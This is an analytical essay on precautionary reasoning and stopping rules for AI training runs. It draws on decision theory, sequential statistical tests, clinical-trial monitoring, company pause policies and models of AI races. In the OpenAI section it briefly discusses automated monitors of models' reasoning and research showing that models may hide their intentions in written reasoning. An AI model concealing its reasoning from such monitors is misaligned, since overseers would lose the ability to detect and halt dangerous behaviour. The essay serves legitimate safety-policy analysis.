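Sunstein accepts that people can sensibly pay for safety. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses only $19.80 on average. He objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however thin the evidence and however high the costs. Regulation can also endanger people and the environment. Strict testing keeps unsafe drugs off the market but also keeps useful ones from patients,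 and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A strong principle therefore forbids every option, from no regulation to the strictest.

By this argument, halting the training run also needs a justification. If the finished system might have led to new treatments, halting it could harm people's health. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They feel losses more sharply than missed gains, for example, and often assume that nature is harmless.

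The usual reply is that Sunstein has picked an implausible version. Most versions require a threat of serious harm, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites case studies in which officials ignored early warnings, and the resulting damage was far worse than any that precaution would have caused. The reply answers the charge that every version is incoherent, a problem Steel's consistency requirement is designed to prevent. But a collection of ignored warnings is not a fair sample of all warnings. Whoever invokes the principle against a training run still has to compare the dangers of halting with those of continuing.

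### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson, a co-author of the 2002 paper by Sandin and colleagues, argued in 2006 that precaution is incoherent as a rule for choosing acts. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the premises of his main theorem. In simpler words, they are:

- Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, the other act is better.
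- Dominance: if one act has outcomes at least as good as another's in every state, the second is not preferred to the first.
- The Archimedean condition: some non-negligible change in the chance of a catastrophe can exactly balance a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes.
- Total order: preferences are complete, asymmetric and transitive. (Transitive means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.)

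Peterson proved that no rule can satisfy all of these at once, and concluded that precaution should go.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, derives a contradiction from weaker premises. He drops dominance and requires only that some extra benefit can make up for a small extra chance of catastrophe. Suppose a 5-percentage-point difference in the chance of catastrophe is "sufficient" for the precautionary premise to apply. Start with a training run that has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. A second run has a 6 percent chance but offers enough extra medical benefit to be at least as good. A third has a 7 percent chance and still more benefit, and so on up to 10 percent. By transitivity, the last run is at least as good as the first. But its chance of catastrophe is 5 points higher, so by the precautionary premise it is worse.

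Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, but precaution may matter most when people can't make one. Stefánsson replies that nobody has yet formulated a precise and plausible rule for such cases, precautionary or otherwise.

Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's version misses the point of precaution because it is based only on each act's most likely catastrophe. For example, one plan for repairing a leaking nuclear plant could kill the repair team in one way, with a 10 percent chance, while another could kill them in five ways, each with a 4 percent chance. Peterson's version favors the second plan because 4 is less than 10, although that plan is twice as dangerous overall. Stefánsson answers that the five ways lead to the same outcome, so an analyst should treat them as one catastrophe. He admits that the problem returns when the catastrophes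 differ, and limits his own claims to acts with only one possible catastrophe.

Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the Archimedean condition. If a catastrophe is so bad that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for it, a supporter of precaution should reject that condition. Steel also objects to it, because exact balancing requires numbers that people don't have. Stefánsson's weaker condition does not require exact balancing, and he considers refusing every trade-off too implausible. *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2017) defends the original proof, and *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) maintains the objections.

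The philosopher Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since extended the proof to cases in which people cannot compare all the probabilities or values. One of his theorems assumes only the precautionary premise and that, in at least one pair of acts, the riskier act is acceptable even though it is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. These assumptions contradict each other almost immediately, because the premise forbids any such exception. The result is therefore hard to avoid, but also less damaging than the word "incoherent" suggests, since it shows that supporters must choose between a rule without exceptions and one that allows trade-offs.

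Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. The first step is to keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one reasonable prior, and the second is to choose the one with the best worst-case expected value. With estimates from 5 to 40 percent, continuing and pausing both pass the first step, and the second selects pausing. The philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues prefer to avoid catastrophe first and then maximise expected value. In that order the laboratory would stop, because pausing and then running an imperfect test leaves a 1 to 8 percent chance of finishing a bad system.

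### Small risks that add up

Supporters could instead set a threshold and ignore any chance of catastrophe below it. This avoids the chain of small steps, but Stefánsson shows that such a rule can allow every part of a plan and forbid the whole, even when the parts don't affect one another. For example, a government might approve each of several farm chemicals and then find that the rule forbids approving all of them together.

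A laboratory that allowed any training run with less than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe could exceed that risk over several runs. If each run had a 4 percent chance, the laboratory would approve them all, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 8 percent over two independent runs and about 34 percent over ten. To keep the total risk of ten runs within 5 percent, it would have to limit each to about half a percent. It would also need to know how many runs there will be, including other laboratories' runs if the limit is meant to protect the public. Stefánsson regards this as a serious practical drawback, since nobody can assess every future decision at once.

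### Precaution and advanced AI

Stefánsson uses AI as an example of a trade-off that people already accept. He notes that many scholars have warned of catastrophic risks from AI, yet most people are happy for research to continue because they expect safer roads and better medical diagnoses. That shows people do not treat every increase in risk as forbidden, but it is little evidence of how much risk they would accept if they could vote on a particular system. Stewart is more cautious and uses AI research as an example of severe uncertainty, since slowing it might help prevent extinction or might delay better lives for millions.

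Others have proposed precautionary rules. In a 2023 open letter, which Stewart cites, researchers and technology executives asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement signed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers and sets a high standard, but in principle the ban could end.

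In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against drastic restrictions on AI. They think such restrictions would do harm if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, partly by concentrating power, and they prefer policies that make society more resilient whether or not it does. Like Sunstein, they treat precaution as having dangers of its own.

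Part of the disagreement is about how much people would give up by halting. The 2025 statement distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools that could improve health and prosperity. If weaker systems could provide 80 of the laboratory's 100 units, stopping would be worth 80, and finishing a good system would add only 20. Continuing would then make sense only if p were below 4 percent, and pausing for the test would be better than stopping only if p were below about 10 percent. Gardiner's condition on gains would nearly hold in this case, but it would fail if the important benefits require the most powerful systems. Better evidence about what weaker systems can do might narrow the dispute, even if people still disagreed about the chance of catastrophe.

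### When a pause is cheap and when it isn't

The economist Alan Randall recommends remedies that protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more evidence a remedy is likely to produce, the less evidence he thinks people should need before using it. Pausing to run a good test fits this recommendation well. In the laboratory's example, pausing is better than continuing once p is above about 7 percent, while stopping is the best option only above about 47 percent. A warning can therefore justify suspending the run even when it is much too weak to justify abandoning it. In its guidelines, the European Commission similarly asks for measures that are proportional and open to review as new data arrive.

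If a pause would lose 40 units instead of 5, perhaps because key staff would leave, it is the best option only when p is between about 18 and 25 percent. The reviewer who puts p at 15 percent would now continue, and the one who puts it at 40 percent would stop. If proportionality means weighing the losses from a remedy against the expected harm, it can't resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about the expected harm.

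The laboratory should then look for an option between continuing and stopping. Suppose it could finish the run under containment that lost 10 units but halved the damage from a bad system, from 400 to 200. If pausing were not possible, containment would be the best option for any estimate between 5 and 30 percent, which covers most of the reviewers' range. Under Steel's principle, the laboratory should choose containment only if it met the safety target. If the target were to avoid catastrophe, and a loss of 200 still counted as one, the laboratory would have to stop.

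## Stopping rules written in advance

A safety target restrains a laboratory only if managers still apply it after an alarm, when they will probably be under more pressure than when they chose it. They can prepare by setting a stopping rule in advance, which is a condition under which a process must halt.

### Why decide before the alarm

By the time an alarm sounds, the laboratory may have spent a fortune on the run, and people find sunk costs hard to ignore. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to pick one of two divisions of a company to fund, and later to decide how much of another $20 million it should get. Students gave a division that had done badly about $13 million on average if they had chosen it themselves, and about $9 million if somebody else had.

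A manager who wants to continue can also reinterpret the result. The laboratory's test is four times as likely to flag a bad system as a good one. If the manager persuades colleagues that the true ratio is less than about 1.4, a 15 percent estimate will stay below the break-even point even after a flag. The manager may find a real fault in the test, but few people would have looked as hard for one if the test had not flagged the system.

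### Looking more than once

A stopping rule also has to allow for repeated testing. If each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, five independent tests of a good system will raise at least one false alarm 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). With the laboratory's test, which flags 20 percent of good systems, that figure rises to 67 percent. Halting after any flag therefore becomes a stricter rule with each added test. If the rule is instead to keep testing until the system passes, a test that misses 20 percent of bad systems would let 67 percent of them through within five tries.

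The problem is milder when each look includes the data from earlier ones. Suppose researchers compare two groups of patients after each fifth of the data arrives, using the usual 5 percent threshold every time. If the treatment does nothing, they have about a 14 percent chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. With enough looks, they are almost certain to find one.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows for repeated looks, which inspectors could use on batches of munitions. It works like this:

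1. Choose α, the acceptable chance of rejecting a good system, and β, the acceptable chance of accepting a bad one.
2. After each result, work out the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely all the results so far would be if the system were bad than if it were good.
3. Reject the system if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, accept it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise test again.

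For the laboratory, each flag multiplies the ratio by 4 and each clear result divides it by 4. If the laboratory accepts a 6 percent chance of either error, the limits are about 15.7 and 1/15.7. It should stop the run once flags outnumber clear results by two, and resume once clear results outnumber flags by two. This takes about three tests on average, while always running five tests and following the majority would give almost the same error rates. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other rule with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

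A reviewer who starts with a 15 percent chance that the system is bad would raise it to 74 percent if the results meet the rule's condition for stopping, and lower it to 1 percent if they meet the condition for resuming. The plan is worth about 62 to this reviewer, compared with 51 for a single test, even though each test loses 5 units.

Wald's test has no fixed end, whereas medical trials usually have a maximum size and a few scheduled looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary for such trials in 1979. At each look, the statistician calculates Z, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the amount by which chance alone would make the difference vary). Someone who looked only once would need a Z of 1.96, in either direction, to keep false alarms to 5 percent. With K equally spaced looks, the requirement at look k is

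Z needed = C × √(K/k)

where C depends on the number of looks and the overall false-alarm rate. For five looks and a rate of 5 percent, C is 2.04.

| Look | Z needed to halt | Chance of a Z this large at that look if the treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Early on, only a very large difference is enough to justify halting. But the threshold at the last look is close to the ordinary 1.96, so researchers lose little by having looked earlier. Stuart Pocock's alternative uses a threshold of 2.41 at every look, which makes it easier to halt early but harder to reach a conclusion at the end.

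### How clinical trials halt

Doctors who test a new drug don't yet know its value. Most accept that they may randomly assign patients to treatments only under equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that this uncertainty need only exist among experts as a group. Individual doctors can have firm opinions, as the laboratory's reviewers do, provided their informed colleagues disagree.

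Equipoise can end as data arrive, so someone has to monitor the results. In large trials this is usually an independent board of doctors, statisticians and others with no stake in the outcome. The board reviews the interim figures and recommends whether to continue. The researchers running the trial normally do not see these figures. The board treats the statistical stopping boundaries as guidelines and can consider other evidence.

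Many boards use different boundaries for benefit and harm. Halting for benefit may change how doctors treat thousands of future patients, so the evidence should be very strong. A board that sees signs of harm doesn't need to prove that the drug is dangerous, because patients shouldn't keep taking risks once a benefit has become unlikely. A board could use O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for benefit and Pocock's for harm.

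The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why a boundary for harm matters. Heart-attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were known to be more likely to die, and doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. From 1987, the trial's doctors tried these drugs on patients, then randomly assigned those whose heartbeats improved to either the drug that had worked or a placebo. The original plan tested only for benefit, but the monitoring board added a boundary for harm.

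In April 1989 the board recommended halting two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. That gives a Z of about 3.9, enough to cross the boundary in the table at any look after the first, although the trial used its own boundary. A third drug, moricizine, continued into a second trial, which was halted in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

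The drugs had passed the test doctors were using, which was whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Some heart-attack survivors die anyway, so the 56 deaths revealed the harm only when compared with deaths in the placebo group.

Trials halted early because the results look good tend to overstate the benefit. In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials halted early for benefit with 424 similar trials that were not. The relative risks in the early-halted trials were 29 percent lower on average. So if a treatment prevented 20 percent of bad outcomes in the other trials, it would typically appear to prevent about 43 percent in those halted early. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths, and formal stopping rules did not remove it.

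Trials tend to halt when luck has made a treatment look better than it is. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected that comparing halted trials with those that carried on overstates the problem, because the trials that carried on include those in which luck went the other way. Someone who applies Bayes's rule with a sound starting estimate needs no further correction, since that estimate already allows for luck. But a laboratory that resumes as soon as its test scores look good enough, and takes those scores at face value, will probably be too optimistic.

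### Where the comparison with a training run fails

The hundreds of patients in a trial each provide mostly separate evidence, but a laboratory has only one run, and its tests often share faults. If the laboratory kept repeating a scenario that always gave the same result for a given model, the rule of waiting for a lead of two would stop 20 percent of good systems instead of 6 percent.

The laboratory also has no control group. It can give the same tests to an older model, but the two models will differ in ability as well as safety, and the comparison can't show what the world would be like without the new one.

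The most serious difference is in who is harmed and how suddenly. Patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and their deaths usually come gradually enough for a board to count them. The worst harm from an AI system might come all at once after its release, to people who never agreed to the risk. The laboratory therefore has to watch for substitutes for that harm, such as rule-breaking in tests, which may be as misleading as irregular heartbeats were. It could still appoint an independent board, as trials do, though AI companies have mostly kept decisions about halting for themselves.

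### The rules that companies have adopted

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that AI developers specify how capable a model they can handle safely and when continuing would be too dangerous without better protections. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

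In August 2026, OpenAI described two rules in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's commitment to pause was in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* until February 2026, when the company replaced that policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The European Union sets out its approach in a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with its AI Act.

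| Rule | Trigger | Burden of proof | Who decides | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 30-minute rule | Monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary | Staff must show that the alert is false | Safety, security and research teams | None specified |
| OpenAI, "cannot rule out" | Tests and experts cannot rule out a Critical ability | The company must rule it out | The company, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | The activity meets stricter security requirements |
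| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs security the company lacks | The company must show that a model is below the threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The security is in place and the company has shown that it is sufficient |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | The company has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or all such competitors have strong safety measures | The company must argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or match its competitors' safety | The same two people, plus the board and a trust in some cases | The company meets that standard, or no longer has a significant lead where the rule depended on one |
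| EU Code of Practice | The company judges a risk unacceptable | The company must assess the risk against its own criteria | The company | Safeguards make the risk acceptable |

### OpenAI's 30 minutes

OpenAI uses automated monitors to check its models' actions and written reasoning. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

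With this rule, people don't have to agree on a probability during an emergency. It makes sense if a short pause loses little. For example, if halting a run for a few hours loses 0.1 units and a real breach would do 40 units of harm, pausing is worthwhile when more than one in 400 unresolved alerts is real.

Even a monitor with a 1 percent chance of a serious false alarm each day has a 45 percent chance of raising at least one in 60 days. OpenAI tries to limit false alarms by passing suspicious cases from simple detectors to more powerful ones. It estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. If false alarms are still common, tired staff may become too quick to dismiss a real alarm, especially since some of the people deciding will want the run to continue.

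The rule also can't halt anything the monitors miss. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

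### When a company cannot rule out a danger

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in a model called Astra. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter standard.

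OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The company in effect acts on the high end of its range of estimates.

Ruling out dangerous behavior takes extensive testing. To be 95 percent confident that a model does something dangerous in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, testers need 59 independent attempts with no dangerous result. For a limit of one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. These results cover only the methods they tried, and OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools may reveal more capabilities.

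A trigger this sensitive will often go off for models that are not dangerous. That is reasonable when the response is to move work into a more secure environment, but would be much harder to defend if the response were to abandon the model. The trigger also depends on what a model could do, so a well-intentioned model with Critical abilities would set it off too.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

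Under Anthropic's old policy, the company had to fully assess any model that was much more capable than the last one assessed, or that had been improved for six months. If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was far enough below a dangerous threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. If the necessary security was not ready, it would not train equally or more capable models, and would pause any training run that reached that level. If temporary protections also proved inadequate, it would delete the model's weights, making the stop permanent.

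The policy was less rigid than this suggests. In 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a broader argument for safety, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious. The policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In July, Anthropic said in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too,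 but did not commit to doing so.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, still make the main decisions. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' systems are dangerous anyway, it also needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. Anthropic must also publish regular reports on its models' risks and explain whether the benefits justify them.

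Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change besides the concern that a company pausing alone would fall behind. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. By the time a longer study was finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself.

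Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that people rarely know enough to make good binding commitments about AI, and that a bad one can push a company into burdensome work that does little for safety. He saw signs, too, that the old policy was distorting risk assessments. According to Williams and Freund, this could happen because a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a very burdensome response.

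A weakness of stopping rules is that they fix only what managers must do after a trigger, so any pressure to avoid stopping falls on the judgment of whether the trigger has occurred. Clinical trials reduce the problem by counting deaths and giving the figures to outsiders. Anthropic's old thresholds were much harder to measure, and its own executives judged whether a model had crossed them.

Critics reply that people had relied on the commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had earlier insisted that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change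 the commitment any time".

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was bound. Some of his critics don't want the old rule back. Habryka calls it unworkable but thinks Anthropic should be held accountable for breaking a promise. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a commitment the company would not have kept.

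The laboratory's pause is worthwhile only if managers have at least a one-in-six chance of acting on a flag. That chance can easily be high enough if they might occasionally rewrite the rule, but not if they would rewrite it whenever following it became burdensome. Karnofsky's argument supports clearer triggers and outside judges at least as strongly as it supports removing the commitment.

### The EU Code of Practice

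*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the EU's safety rules for the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must specify in advance which systemic risks (large-scale dangers to the public) they would accept. They then use those criteria to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using a model, according to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. If the risks are unacceptable, they must add safeguards (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

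The Code therefore requires each company to have a stopping rule but lets it decide much of the content. Two signatories could get the same alarming evaluation result and make opposite decisions because one had set a stricter limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must complete the full process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model. A laboratory halfway through a training run may be months away from such a decision, so it should also specify which results during training would make it halt.

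## Pausing while others continue

If a laboratory follows its stopping rule, a competitor may still finish the same kind of system. The calculations so far gave stopping a value of 0, which is right only if nobody else continues.

### A rival that finishes anyway

Suppose that zero now stands for the world in which nobody finishes such a system, and that whoever finishes first determines the outcome. Suppose also that if the laboratory stops, a rival has an even chance of finishing, and that the rival's system has a 30 percent chance of being bad. The rival's system has an expected value of 100 − 500 × 0.3 = −50, so stopping is worth half of that, or −25. Continuing is still worth 100 − 500p, where p is the chance that the laboratory's own system is bad, so the break-even value of p rises from 20 to 25 percent.

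If r is the chance that the rival finishes and s is the chance that its system is bad, the general formula is

break-even p = (1 − r) × 20% + r × s

A rival that is safer than the laboratory lowers the break-even point. If s is 10 percent, the rival's system is worth +50 and stopping is worth +25, so the break-even point is 15 percent. The reviewer who puts p at 15 percent now sees no advantage in continuing.

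If the laboratory and its rival are equally dangerous, the break-even point is still 20 percent, however likely the rival is to finish. Two laboratories that each have a 30 percent chance of building a bad system should therefore both stop, even if each thinks the other probably won't. "Somebody else will build it anyway" is a reason to continue only for a laboratory that thinks its own system is safer or wants the rewards of winning. But every laboratory can believe it is the safest, and evaluating its own model gives it no evidence about anyone else's.

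A rival also makes pausing slightly less attractive here. With r at one half and s at 30 percent, the reviewer at 15 percent values a pause at 44, down from 51, because a flag now leads to a stop worth −25. Continuing is still worth only 25. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of finishing during the pause, the pause is worth about 35, and continuing at once is better only if that chance exceeds about 20 percent. The reviewer at 40 percent would still rather pause than stop, since stopping gives the rival at least as good an opportunity as pausing does.

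### The unilateralist's curse

Someone may go ahead with a harmful project even if nobody is competing for profit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups that care only about the common good, any one of which can carry out a project alone. Suppose five groups independently judge a project that would in fact do harm, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it. If e is the chance of that error and N is the number of groups, the chance that at least one proceeds is

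1 − (1 − e)^N = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

A project can go ahead when it shouldn't even if no group is biased. The average of the groups' estimates may be quite accurate, but whether the project goes ahead depends on the most optimistic one. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much.

The problem is worst for projects that are only moderately harmful, because these are the easiest to misjudge. In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each group's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the harm is as large as a typical error, a single group goes ahead about 16 percent of the time, but with four groups, at least one goes ahead about half the time. They give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, as many other people could have done. The rabbits went on to destroy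 large areas of farmland.

The 41 percent figure assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If five laboratories relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one proceeded would be closer to 10 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss three ways to lift the curse. The most obvious is for the groups to share their data and reasoning, but this may be slow, and it may be unwise if the information is dangerous. People also often disagree even after hearing all the same arguments.

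A group can instead correct its own estimate, even without talking to the others, by asking what the project is likely to be worth if every other group has looked at it and decided against it. In one version of the model, where projects vary in value about as much as people err in judging them, each of two groups should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 times the typical error. With four groups, the threshold rises to the typical error itself. A laboratory manager who puts p at 15 percent and learns that four competitors have halted similar runs has the same reason to be more cautious.

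Under the remaining approach, people keep their own opinions but defer to a shared procedure when they act, such as an existing law or a majority vote. In the example with five groups, the chance that at least three wrongly approve the project is under 1 percent. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

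It isn't obvious who should vote. A vote limited to those who could carry out the project leaves out anyone who never developed that ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. It also leaves out everyone else the project would affect. A group that intends to proceed whatever the result arguably shouldn't have a vote.

The reverse of the curse occurs when any one group can veto a good project. If five groups have a veto and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting the project, it fails 41 percent of the time. Permanent members of the UN Security Council have a veto over resolutions, and the most worried reviewer has one in a laboratory that uses maxmin. Laboratories would have one too if they agreed that nobody could resume training until all of them were satisfied. One laboratory's refusal can also be enough to defeat an agreement to pause.

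Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that people who defied their peers brought about much of what we now call progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though the officials with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse would have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on the objection. The objection is weaker for a project whose failure nobody could undo, because a society that does not survive a mistake cannot learn from it.

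### Why laboratories race

Real laboratories also want to win. Suppose that two laboratories each have a 30 percent chance of building a bad system, so that whichever finishes first produces an expected −50 for everyone. The winner also gets a private prize of 30, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. One laboratory's expected values are:

| | Rival races | Rival halts |
|---|---|---|
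| Race | −35 | −20 |
| Halt | −50 | 0 |

A laboratory that expects its rival to race should race too, since the harm will probably come anyway and the laboratory might at least win the prize. It should halt if it is confident enough that its rival will also halt, which in this case means believing the rival has at least a 43 percent chance of doing so.

If the prize is 60, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both then race and expect −20 each, although each would get 0 if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it. The laboratories may dispute the numbers that determine which situation they are in. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

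*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more detailed model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

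*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) focuses on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that the other is rational. Two firms develop a technology that may end both their businesses, and a firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has already built. If trust is low, every equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm could do better by changing its plan alone) ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria, much as in the table. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

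In the model in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a chance of disaster that grows with the distance. They can avoid it by moving only as fast as safety does, which the paper calls pacing. Pacing is worth more to both firms than racing if

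yearly chance of disaster > (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. The left side is the constant yearly chance of disaster that would be as bad for the firms as the rising chance they face. If profits grow by 10 percent a year when both race and safety advances at half of top speed, pacing is better when this constant chance is above 5 percent.

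A firm might still gain by breaking away, so the condition does not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and when the danger is high only pacing is. Firms that race forever under a low yearly risk will still have a disaster eventually, but it is too distant to make them slow down. The firms also count only their own lost profits, and would pace in more cases if they cared about everyone else's losses too.

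Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its systems' capabilities until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. AI companies test and use models internally before releasing them.

Rivalry also weakens the usual case for waiting under uncertainty. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard option theory predicts delay when a technology is this uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI. Tan explains this with a model in which each side tries to get there first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence of how people behave in such contests. Players made more unsafe choices when they were behind. They also tended to copy their opponent's previous choice, so one unsafe choice could lead to several more. The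 game was highly simplified, and its players were not running AI companies.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

A laboratory that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to work on safety. Gan, whose model of a laboratory with fast-growing computing power was discussed earlier, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the danger low and to keep the laboratory ahead. The model covers the period between an AI that automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the laboratory uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers.

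The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe threatens at any moment. It combines the danger of operating the current model with the danger of advancing to a stronger one, and safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion:

hazard = (danger of operating + danger per advance × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

The regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, which corresponds to about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasts for a month. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline is 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the laboratory halted, and the model represents the rival only through this deadline.

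Without safety knowledge, operating the final model would create a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan's central figure is that a month of it, at the usual 5 percent of computing power, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all the computing power into safety makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns, and each halving then takes 2.9 months. The calculation is:

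- 5.8 halvings at 2.9 months each take 17.2 months (before rounding).
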